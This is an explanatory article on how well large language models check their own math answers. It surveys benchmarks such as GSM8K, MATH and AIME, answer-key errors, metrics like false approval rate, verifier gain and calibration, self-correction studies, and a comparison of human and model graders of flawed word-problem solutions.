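# How well large language models check their own math answers, compared with human checkers

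## What does it mean for a model to check its own math answer?

In self-verification, a language model judges whether its own answer is correct. A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token, a short piece of text. It writes by repeating that prediction. When a user asks it to check its solution to a math problem, it writes the verdict the same way it wrote the solution, and this process doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct. Math is useful for studying self-verification because many problems have a single correct answer, which researchers can record in advance and use to check both the solution and the verdict.

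Models solve more problems when they write out their working. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model on school problems and found that it solved 20.6% of new ones when it wrote its steps first, and 5.2% when it had to give the answer at once. People used to get a model to write its working by telling it to think step by step. Developers now also train some language models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of working before they answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave the step-by-step instruction to ordinary models but not to reasoning models, which did not need it.

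### The test problems

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released with their paper, contains about 8,500 school math word problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. MATH, a harder benchmark, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) divides them into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and sets aside 5,000 for testing. Some papers, including *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024), test checkers on a sample of 500.

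The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour exam for students who did very well in an earlier round. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two versions a year, so one year's AIME makes a benchmark of 30 problems. Olympiad problems require proofs instead. Students in the USA Mathematical Olympiad have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) also has six problems, worth 42 points in all.

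The best models now solve nearly all competition problems of this kind. The top score on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard was 98.13% in April 2026, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*); the best AI results a year earlier were 35. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks* that they have retired the competition problems on their testing platform, MathArena, partly because scores were near the ceiling and partly because problems may have leaked into training data. High scores also make self-checking hard to study, because a model that gets 98% of its AIME answers right makes, on average, less than one error in a set of 30, which leaves very few wrong answers for a checker to catch.

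### What an answer key can settle

An answer key is the stored list of correct final answers against which a program scores a benchmark. The comparison is trivial for AIME. The UK government's *AIME 2026* test strips the formatting from the model's answer and compares two numbers. MATH is harder to score because an answer may be a fraction, a root or a pair of coordinates. Scoring programs extract and match such formulas by different rules, and *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that the choice of program can change a MATH score by up to 5%. HMMT, another competition, has similar answers, and for these *USA* (2026), a paper on training methods, accepts any expression mathematically equivalent to the stored one.

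Dekoninck and colleagues used a symbolic parser to check models' answers against the correct ones until August 2026, when they switched to a language model. On past responses, the new judge agreed with the true label 99.65% of the time. This figure doesn't show how well models check their own work, because the judge is given the correct answer, while a model checking itself has only the problem and its own solution.

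Answer keys also contain mistakes. In one of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print from GSM8K, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That makes 22 sodas out of 36, so 14 are left. The printed solution adds a stray 3, giving 25 sodas drunk and 11 left. A program using this key would mark a model's correct answer of 14 as wrong.

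Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems had serious errors. Vendrow and colleagues later put the share at about 5%, counting both wrong answer keys and defective questions (in one, a farmer has ten stalls at the start and twenty by the end). In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used labels that mark 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. They also point to errors from grading programs that misread correct answers. Correcting a benchmark can change rankings substantially. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top after it. Benchmarks by professional mathematicians also contain errors, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in its research-level set, FrontierMath.

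Even a perfect answer key covers only the final answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step. Cobbe and colleagues warn that some of the solutions they labelled correct had reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. A proof may have no final answer to compare, which is why the HMMT benchmark leaves out problems that ask for proofs or constructions. Checking a proof requires a reader who can follow the argument, usually an expert. Dekoninck and colleagues call human grading slow and expensive, and they note that language models used as judges show biases, including a preference for their own output. Writing proofs in a formal language such as Lean avoids both problems because a computer can check every step, but models have much more difficulty writing proofs in that form.

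### Four tasks that go by the name of checking

A checker can assess the printed solution to Tina's problem, which gives the answer as 11, in three ways. The simplest is to approve or reject the final answer, and here the checker should reject it. A harder task is to find the first wrong step, which is the line that adds up the sodas. A checker can fail at this and still reject the answer, for instance by solving the problem afresh and getting 14. The third task is to grade the solution. One teacher might give it 5 marks out of 7, since the method is good and one sum is wrong, and another might reasonably give it 4.

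The remaining task is to state a confidence, which is the probability, in words or numbers, that the answer is right. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ask for it as a percentage, and also as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they convert to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. They also measure confidence without asking the model to state it, using the probabilities that a model computes for every possible next token before it writes one. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the model must call its own answer True or False, and the confidence is the probability of True divided by the combined probability of True and False. The result can differ from the percentage the same model would write, so it matters which one a study reports.

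A model may reject an answer without being able to locate the error, or accept one while giving it a confidence of 60%. A good result on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Whose answer, and what happens next

In self-verification, the same model solves the problem and checks the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from checking by another model of the same family, such as a larger version from the same developer, and from checking by a model of a different family. The distinction matters because a model that misread a problem while solving it may well misread it the same way while checking.

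An answer can also be a model's "own" in the sense that the chat software labels it as coming from the model rather than the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues show a model the same answer under each label, so that only the apparent author changes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) instead varies the origin, using wrong answers that the model did not produce and that the prompt attributes to a "candidate". An experiment that changes both the label and the origin at once cannot show which one affected the result.

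Checking an answer is also separate from correcting it. After rejecting an answer, a model still has to find a better one, and it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If it approves a wrong answer, it has no reason to look for another. A model's accuracy after revision therefore depends on both checking and correcting, and it can stay the same even if the model judged its original answers well.

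### One hundred problems

Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 80 right. It then checks its answers and approves 78 of the right ones and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 78 | 14 | 92 |
| Model rejects | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Most of the measures in this field come from these four counts. Self-assessed accuracy is the share of its own answers that a model approves, here 92%. The overestimate is self-assessed accuracy minus true accuracy, or 92 − 80 = 12 points. Checking accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, counting both right answers approved and wrong answers rejected, or 78 + 6 = 84%.

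The false approval rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false rejection rate, or false negative rate, is the share of right answers that the checker rejects, here 2 of 80, or 2.5%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 78 of 92, or about 85%.

Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain in their study of 37 models. It is the checker's precision minus the solver's accuracy, which here is about 85 − 80, or 5 points. If a user discards each rejected answer and has the model try again until the checker approves, the accuracy of the approved answers tends towards the checker's precision. Filtering answers through this model's self-check could therefore raise accuracy by only about 5 points.

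The overestimate follows directly from the two error rates. Write *a* for the share of answers that are right, *f* for the false approval rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. The model approves a fraction 1 − *r* of its right answers and a fraction *f* of its wrong ones, so

self-assessed accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Subtract the true accuracy *a*, and what is left is

overestimate = (*f* × share wrong) − (*r* × share right).

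In the example that is 0.70 × 0.20 − 0.025 × 0.80 = 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.12, the same 12 points as before.

The identity implies that overestimates from benchmarks of different difficulty are not comparable without the error rates behind them. If both error rates stay the same but the problems are harder, so that the model gets only 40 of 100 right, it approves 39 right answers and 42 wrong ones. The overestimate rises from 12 points to 41, although the model is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as before.

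This also means that bad checking can produce a small overestimate, if the two kinds of error cancel out. The table compares the model with two checkers that do no checking. One approves every answer, and the other approves 80 answers at random, so its figures are averages.

| Measure | The model | Approves everything | Approves 80 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessed accuracy | 92% | 100% | 80% |
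| Overestimate | 12 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Checking accuracy | 84% | 80% | 68% |
| False approval rate | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 2.5% | 0% | 20% |
| Precision | about 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Verifier gain | about 5 points | 0 points | 0 points |

The random checker is useless even though it has no overestimate. The checker that approves everything scores 80% on checking accuracy, only 4 points below a model that catches 6 of 20 errors. On a test where the solver gets 98% right, it would score 98%. Checking accuracy therefore means little unless you know how often the solver was right.

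Real models can do worse than they would by approving every answer. In *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a small open model called OLMo 2 7B answered 75.5% of one set of factual questions correctly, but only 28% of its verdicts on its own answers were correct. If it had approved every answer, 75.5% of its verdicts would have been correct. It must have failed to approve most of its right answers, an error that lowers its self-assessed accuracy.

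Mistakes in the answer key distort the false approval rate most, because it is calculated only from the wrong answers, which are few. Suppose that 5 of the 14 falsely approved answers in the example were actually correct but had a wrong key, like the answer 14 to Tina's problem. True accuracy would then be 85%, the overestimate would be 7 points instead of 12, and the false approval rate would be 9 out of 15, or 60%. Five bad keys in a hundred would account for nearly half of the apparent overconfidence. Vendrow and colleagues found about that error rate in GSM8K, though not every bad question would have this effect.

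### Measures for confidence and for grades

Instead of approving or rejecting an answer, a model can give a probability that it is right. The usual standard for these probabilities is calibration, which means that confidence matches accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers to which a model gives 80% should be right. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this standard. To compute it, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. An error of zero is perfect. Suppose the model in the example gives 95% to the 92 answers it approves, of which 84.8% are right, and 35% to the 8 it rejects, of which 25% are right. Its error is then 0.92 × 0.102 + 0.08 × 0.10, or about 0.10.

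The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, averaged over all answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.95² ≈ 0.90 to the sum, while a right answer at the same confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The score for the example is 0.144.

Calibration error and Brier score can rank models differently. A model that gave 80% confidence to each of the hundred answers would have a calibration error of zero, since 80% of them are right. Its Brier score would be 0.16, which is worse than 0.144, because giving every answer the same confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

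Kappa, by contrast, compares two judges, such as a model and a teacher. Two lenient judges will often agree even if neither reads the work, so kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance, which is what a model that approves every answer would get. In the example, the model approves 92% of answers and 80% are correct according to the key, so chance agreement would be 0.92 × 0.80 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 75.2%. Actual agreement is 84%, which gives a kappa of about 0.35.

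Plain kappa is too strict for grades on a scale because it treats 6 against 7 as no better than 0 against 7. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of 7 marks counts 49 times as much as a gap of 1. It then compares the total with the total expected if the same grades were paired by chance. If a teacher grades four proofs 0, 0, 7 and 7, and a model grades them 1, 0, 7 and 6, they match exactly on only two. Plain kappa is then 0.33, while quadratic weighted kappa is 0.98.

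## How often do models approve their own wrong answers?

In early studies of self-checking, researchers asked a model to review its answer and revise it if necessary. They compared accuracy before and after, but did not count how often the model approved or rejected its answers. One such method raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 7%, which suggested that models could find and fix their own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the gain to the experimenters' use of the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model revised only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall. Under this rule, accuracy will usually rise even if the model's reviews are worthless, because a second guess is sometimes right.

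Huang and colleagues ran the procedure on GSM8K with and without the answer key. In each round, the model reviewed its previous solution, wrote feedback on it, and answered the problem again with that feedback available. Without the answer key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
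| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Every model did worse after reviewing its own work. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test problems, while the other models answered a random sample of 200, in which each problem counts for half a percentage point. GPT-4 had 191 right answers at first and 178 after two reviews, so it must have replaced at least 13 right answers with wrong ones. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

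Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct, but their figures don't separate that judgment from the ability to correct an answer. The losses in accuracy also come from right answers that the model gave up, which is the opposite of approving wrong ones. The losses depend partly on the wording of the prompt, though no wording raised GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-2 above its first score. GPT-4-Turbo fell to 88.0% in one round when told to report any serious problems in its answer, but scored 91.0% when asked to verify whether the answer was correct and explain why. The difference was much larger for Llama-2, which scored 43.5% with the first prompt and 58.0% with the second.

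*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes this conclusion, arguing that self-correction works if the prompt does not hint at an error and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, is zero. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, so some answers would have changed on a second attempt even without review. But they ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero, and those models also did worse after reviewing their answers. The 2024 paper's evidence covers four models and six datasets but has no error bars, and much of its analysis uses a set of commonsense questions.

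Reviewing also takes computation that a user could use for fresh attempts. Two rounds of review take five calls to the model. In a separate GSM8K test, Huang and colleagues found that an earlier version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer, 82.5% with a majority vote over three answers and 88.2% with a vote over nine.

### Verdicts without revision

To find out how often a model approves its own wrong answers, the experimenter has to stop at the verdict. An appendix to *When Verification Fails* (2026) reports a test of this kind. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 200 AIME problems and then accepted or rejected each solution. The published counts imply these results:

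| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 21 | 56 | 77 |
| Model rejects | 6 | 117 | 123 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

The model approved 56 of its 173 wrong answers, a false approval rate of 32%. That is well below the 70% in the previous section's made-up example, but the overestimate is larger because most of the answers were wrong. The model approved 38.5% of all its answers and got 13.5% right, an overestimate of 25 percentage points.

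The model rejected 117 wrong answers, but it identified the mistake in only 30 of them and gave an invalid reason for rejecting the other 87. A stricter prompt cut false approvals from 56 to 42 but raised the number of right answers rejected from 6 to 8, out of 27. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model that solves over 90% of such problems, labeled the answers right or wrong. With so few right answers, a handful of wrong labels would noticeably change the figures for them.

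### Checking one's own family

One small model on one exam cannot show whether better solvers are better or worse at catching their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues tested this on 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Sixteen were base models, trained only to predict text. The other 21 had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and, in newer families, to reason at length. The nine tasks were GSM8K, 963 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, two sets of general academic questions, a set of graduate-level science questions, a commonsense test, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that make a formula true.

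Each model solved the problems, and the models then judged their own and one another's answers. The prompt told the checker that it was a teacher evaluating a student's answer, even when the answer was its own. Nothing in the prompt identified the author, so any leniency a model showed towards its own work came from the content of the answer.

Among the 21 post-trained models, those that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts overall. But the better solvers had higher false approval rates when they checked their own answers or those of other models in their family, and slightly lower rates when they checked answers from other families. Verifier gain was smallest for self-checking, somewhat larger within a family, and largest across families. Better solvers gained no more from self-checking than worse ones did.

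The link between false approvals and verifier gain follows from the definitions. Let *a* be the solver's accuracy, *f* the false approval rate, *r* the false rejection rate and *s* the share of answers that the checker approves. Precision is *a*(1 − *r*)/*s*. Subtracting *a* and simplifying gives

verifier gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r* − *f*) / *s*.

The gain is zero when the checker approves wrong answers at the same rate as right ones (*f* = 1 − *r*). In the hundred-problem example, halving the false approval rate would raise the gain from about 5 points to about 12.

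The formula also shows that a good solver has less to gain from any checker. For a solver with 95% accuracy, a checker with the error rates in the example would add only 1.4 points. This complicates the comparison between families, because Lu and colleagues averaged each checker's results over whichever models fell into each group. A strong model had few errors to catch when checking its own work, but often had many when checking other families, whose solvers were often weaker. Some of the cross-family advantage for strong checkers would therefore appear even if they were equally lenient towards every model. The false approval rates are better evidence of leniency, because they count only wrong answers and don't depend on how many there are.

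How often a model approves its own wrong answers depends on how hard the errors are to recognize. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another on several kinds of task, including 2,347 math problems, and found that checkers missed many more errors when the solver was strong. A weak solver's mistakes tend to be easier to see. When a model checks its own work, a stronger model is a better checker but also has subtler mistakes to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the individual steps of difficult solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed errors most often in its own work, but GPT-5 also missed Gemini's errors more often than its own.

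The subtlety of the errors is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Within the DeepSeek family, larger checkers had higher false approval rates. The largest model in a family checks only answers from smaller models, while the smallest checks only answers from larger ones, so the largest should have had easier errors to find.

The other explanation is that related models make the same mistakes. For example, a problem from the February 2025 HMMT competition asks for the number of ways to place the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle, counting rotations as different, so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. The 7 must sit between 1 and 2. The 6 must then sit next to the 3 and either the 1 or the 2, and the 4 and 5 fill the remaining places in either order. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 circles, counting mirror images separately, and each has seven rotations, for a total of 56 arrangements. According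 to *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model wrongly excluded the arrangements with 6 next to 1 and answered 28. Two existing self-correction methods left that answer unchanged, while a program that listed every arrangement found 56. A checker that repeats the count with the same exclusion will get 28 again and take the agreement as confirmation. This case was chosen to illustrate a success of the paper's own method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

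Lu and colleagues tested for shared mistakes indirectly, by measuring how similar two models' solutions were. They turned each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. Among 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs, checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. For cross-family pairs, greater similarity also went with a lower verifier gain. A second measure, based on how predictable the solver's text was to the checker, gave the same result for cross-family pairs after adjusting for each solver. These are correlations, and similar models may also share a level of skill or a writing style.

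Some of the study's "cross-family" pairs are closely related models. Lu and colleagues counted the base and post-trained versions of a model as different families, and their DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. This overlap probably makes the benefit of an unrelated checker look smaller than it is.

### Do reasoning models check while they solve?

Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the two families with the most training in reasoning, gained the least from self-checking. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work before answering, so another check adds little. To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

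This is consistent with the hypothesis, but a keyword search doesn't show whether a check helped. A model may write "wait" and then repeat the same reasoning. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most of these apparent checks had little effect on the final answer. If so, they would not explain why a second check finds so little. A more direct test would suppress the checks during solving and measure whether a separate check then helped more.

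Comparing models before and after post-training is more informative because it keeps the model family the same. Post-training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When checking their own work, post-trained models in both families approved a larger share of wrong answers, though they rejected fewer right ones, and the verifier gain fell. They became better at checking answers from other families.

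Lu and colleagues found that verdicts were more accurate relative to solving accuracy on both GSM8K's school problems and AIME's competition problems than on the knowledge tests, and that the gains from checking were higher. They plot these results but don't give separate figures. They found the same for Sudoku and 3SAT, where checking a finished answer is much easier than finding one. On factual questions, a model that doesn't know the answer can't check it either. Even on the math benchmarks, self-checking added little. AIME also didn't fit the overall trend between solving accuracy and gain, possibly because some models had seen similar problems in training.

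### A conflicting result from base models

An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), appears to contradict the finding that stronger models benefit less from checking themselves. In it, base models wrote 128 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem and then judged them. The main measure, the generation-verification gap, is similar to verifier gain. It is the accuracy of the solutions a model kept after judging them minus the accuracy of all its solutions.

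Nearly all checking methods failed to improve the results of small models such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 and Llama-2 7B, though these models solved a fair number of problems. Among larger models, those pretrained with more computation had larger relative gaps, at least when they reasoned before scoring each solution from 1 to 10. The relative gap is the improvement from checking divided by the room left for improvement. If one model improves from 50% to 55% and another from 90% to 92%, the first removes a tenth of its errors and the second a fifth, so the second has twice the relative gap even though it gains 2 points rather than 5. Song and colleagues found no comparable trend in the gap measured in points, which is the measure Lu and colleagues use.

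The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Song and colleagues also tested older model families, in which Lu and colleagues too found larger self-checking gains. The gains that Song and colleagues measured were also not large. For Qwen-2 models of four sizes, filtering by a single method added between 0.2 and 5.3 points. The models most often gave their own GSM8K solutions a score of 10 out of 10.

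Song and colleagues also varied the solver and the checker separately, using the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew as the checker got stronger and shrank as the solver got stronger, with the other model held fixed. The finding about stronger checkers supports outside checking, and because the solver stays the same, it avoids the complication in Lu and colleagues' averages. It also suggests that an outside checker has to be good enough.

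### Choosing among eight answers

Jain (2026), in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested newer models on a related task. A model wrote eight solutions to each of 86 AIME problems and then picked the one it judged best, rather than accepting or rejecting a single answer. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct solution for 47 of the 86 problems (54.7%) and picked a correct one for 36 (41.9%). For the other 11 of those 47, it picked a wrong solution even though it had also written a correct one.

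Jain reports that this recovers 36% of the possible gain. Taking the accuracy of a single solution, *p*, as the starting point, the possible gain is 54.7 − *p* and the actual gain is 41.9 − *p*, so

(41.9 − *p*) / (54.7 − *p*) = 0.36, which gives *p* ≈ 34.7.

One solution chosen at random would therefore be right about 35% of the time. When the model picked the answer it judged best, accuracy rose by about 7 points, so its judgment was clearly of some use. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible gain, a slightly larger share. The better solver had the larger gap, in points, between how often it could find a right answer and how often it chose one. Jain takes this as evidence that the problem grows with ability, though it is a single comparison between two models.

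Jain then had different models choose among the same solutions. A stronger checker from another family raised the score by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. This agrees with Song and colleagues' findings, but with only 86 problems, the stronger checker made just three more right choices and the weaker one two fewer. Even if the stronger checker gained three problems and lost none, a difference that lopsided would arise by chance a quarter of the time between two equally good checkers. This was also a workshop study, and both models scored far below the 98% that the best models reach on AIME.

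Majority voting did not close the gap either, although it had worked well for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Voting succeeds when the right answer is the most frequent one. If a model finds the right answer once in eight tries and makes the same mistake twice, voting selects a wrong answer, while a checker that could recognize a correct solution would still find the right one.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

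All of these measures treat an answer as right if it matches the key. Suppose that 8 of the 80 right answers in the hundred-problem example rest on invalid reasoning, and that the model approves all eight. Measured against the key, those approvals are correct. If answers also needed valid reasoning to count as right, true accuracy would be 72%, the overestimate would rise from 12 points to 20, and the false approval rate would rise from 70% to 79%. A checker that rejected all eight for their invalid reasoning would score worse against the key, because each would count as a false rejection.

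On hard problems, the share of such answers can be far higher than in this example. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues using 455 IMO shortlist problems. When the final answer was right, the whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini and 0% for DeepSeek-R1. These models are well behind current ones, and olympiad problems often have answers that are easy to guess but hard to prove.

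Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined solutions in which a small Qwen model reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. The most common fault was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out that *x* is zero. In other solutions, the model inferred a general rule from a few cases or jumped from a confused derivation straight to the right answer. The researchers call these jumps miracle steps and suspect that the model has memorized some of the answers. When they made it answer without showing any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses on 83% of the problems where it had made such a jump, compared with 63% for other kinds of flawed solution.

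Stronger models were then tested on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The questions were chosen to expose flawed reasoning, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

A model that reads the whole solution could in principle catch errors that an answer key misses. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports a test in which three models judged 720 solutions in several languages. Changing a number in the middle of the working, while leaving the final answer right, did not measurably change how often any judge accepted the solution. Changing only the final number cut acceptance by 75 percentage points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6. The third judge, a smaller model derived from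 DeepSeek-R1, still accepted 71% of these wrong answers.

In another version, the wrong value ran through the working as well as the final answer. V4-Flash accepted these solutions 25% of the time and Qwen3.6 54% of the time, both more often than when only the final answer was wrong, even though more of the solution was incorrect. The models seem to have relied partly on whether the answer agreed with the working. They were not checking their own solutions, but checking for agreement would be a weak test of those too, because a model that makes a mistake early on usually carries it through to the end.

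## Do people or models grade word-problem solutions better?

When a solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, a grader can find the fault only by following the steps. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked 195 people and nine reasoning models to grade such solutions and to solve problems of the same kind. The people solved 80.8% of their problems and marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions. Every model solved at least 94.7% of its problems, but most marked down a smaller share of the flawed solutions than the people did. The models' shares ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

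### How the test works

Sun and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, a 2024 collection of model-written solutions to similar problems. They added one of four flaws to each correct solution or its question, but kept the final answer. The table shows the flaws on a problem from their grading instructions, in which half the students in a class of 24 are reading, a third are playing board games, and the rest are catching up on homework. The correct solution is 24 / 2 = 12, 24 / 3 = 8, 12 + 8 = 20 and 24 − 20 = 4.

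| Flaw | What changes | In the example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question loses a fact that the solution needs | The question asks only how many students are catching up on homework | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | The steps appear in random order | The solution subtracts 20 from 24 before working out the 20 | 259 |
| Missing step | An essential step disappears | The line 12 + 8 = 20 is gone | 228 |
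| Circular argument | The solution asserts its answer instead of deriving it | The answer is 4 because only 4 completes the class | 256 |

The researchers prompted Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to write the circular arguments in confident academic language with no real calculation. They checked all the altered solutions by hand.

The study also used two control sets of 861 solutions each. Both the reasoning and the answer were right in one set and wrong in the other. A grader who looked only at the final answer would do well on both control sets but would give full marks to every flawed solution in the main set. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the wrong solutions too, so the models might have recognized its style rather than the errors. To test this, Sun and colleagues had Gemini imitate the style of the original solutions in 240 new examples. Five of the models still caught between 88.8% and 99.6%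 of them.

People and models graded solutions on the same scale, from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (no flaws), and saw the same six graded examples. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a flawless solution or anything below 3 for a flawed one, so graders did not have to identify the flaw or agree on how serious it was. When the models marked a flawed solution down, they usually gave it 0 or 1.

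The researchers recruited the human graders, American adults with at least a high-school education, through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three from each set, and never saw the same problem twice. They could use a calculator but not AI, and they earned a small bonus for every correct item.

### What people and models scored

| Task | 195 people | Nine reasoning models |
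|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Giving full marks to a flawless solution | 83.1% | 90.5% to 96.6% |
| Marking down a solution with bad reasoning and a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% to 99.9% |
| Marking down a solution with bad reasoning and a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

The people graded flawed solutions almost as well when the answer was right as when it was wrong. Every model did at least 14 points worse when the answer was right, and o1 did at least 72 points worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.9%) also beat the people, but DeepSeek-R1 (53.7%) and GPT-5 (51.6%) did little better than chance.

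Part of the human graders' success came from strictness, since they also marked down 16.9% of the flawless solutions. One way to allow for this is to subtract the share of flawed solutions that received full marks from the share of flawless ones that did. The human graders' difference is 83.1 − 25.5 = 57.6 points. GPT-5 gave full marks to 48.4% of the flawed solutions, so its difference is at most 96.6 − 48.4 = 48.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's is at least 90.5 − 21.1 = 69.4 points. The human graders still score between the two models.

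Sun and colleagues emphasize the gap between solving and grading scores, which was 6.3 points for the people and much larger for the models. This gap is a poor measure of grading ability because it also depends on how well the grader solves problems. Claude Fable 5 graded better than the people even though its gap was at least 11 points. Its gap was wider only because it solved nearly every problem.

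The two groups also graded different mixes of problems. The people graded only solutions to GSM8K problems, while 522 of the 1,001 flawed solutions the models graded were to MATH problems, on which the models did worse. The models' overall results are therefore worse than their results on GSM8K alone. Sun and colleagues plot the models' results for each benchmark but don't give the numbers.

How well the graders did depended on the kind of flaw. Most models caught circular arguments, but many had trouble with shuffled steps. All the models did badly on missing steps, and human graders were close to chance on them. Much of Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead came from catching missing premises and shuffled steps.

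People took less time to grade a solution than to solve a problem. The models wrote more when grading the flawed solutions than when solving problems, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their errors.

Checking each step separately did not remove the weakness either. Sun and colleagues tested several process reward models, which are trained to score every step of a solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps. It did slightly worse on MATH than on GSM8K, with 74% against 76% on the original benchmarks and 58% against 64% on the ProcessBench versions.

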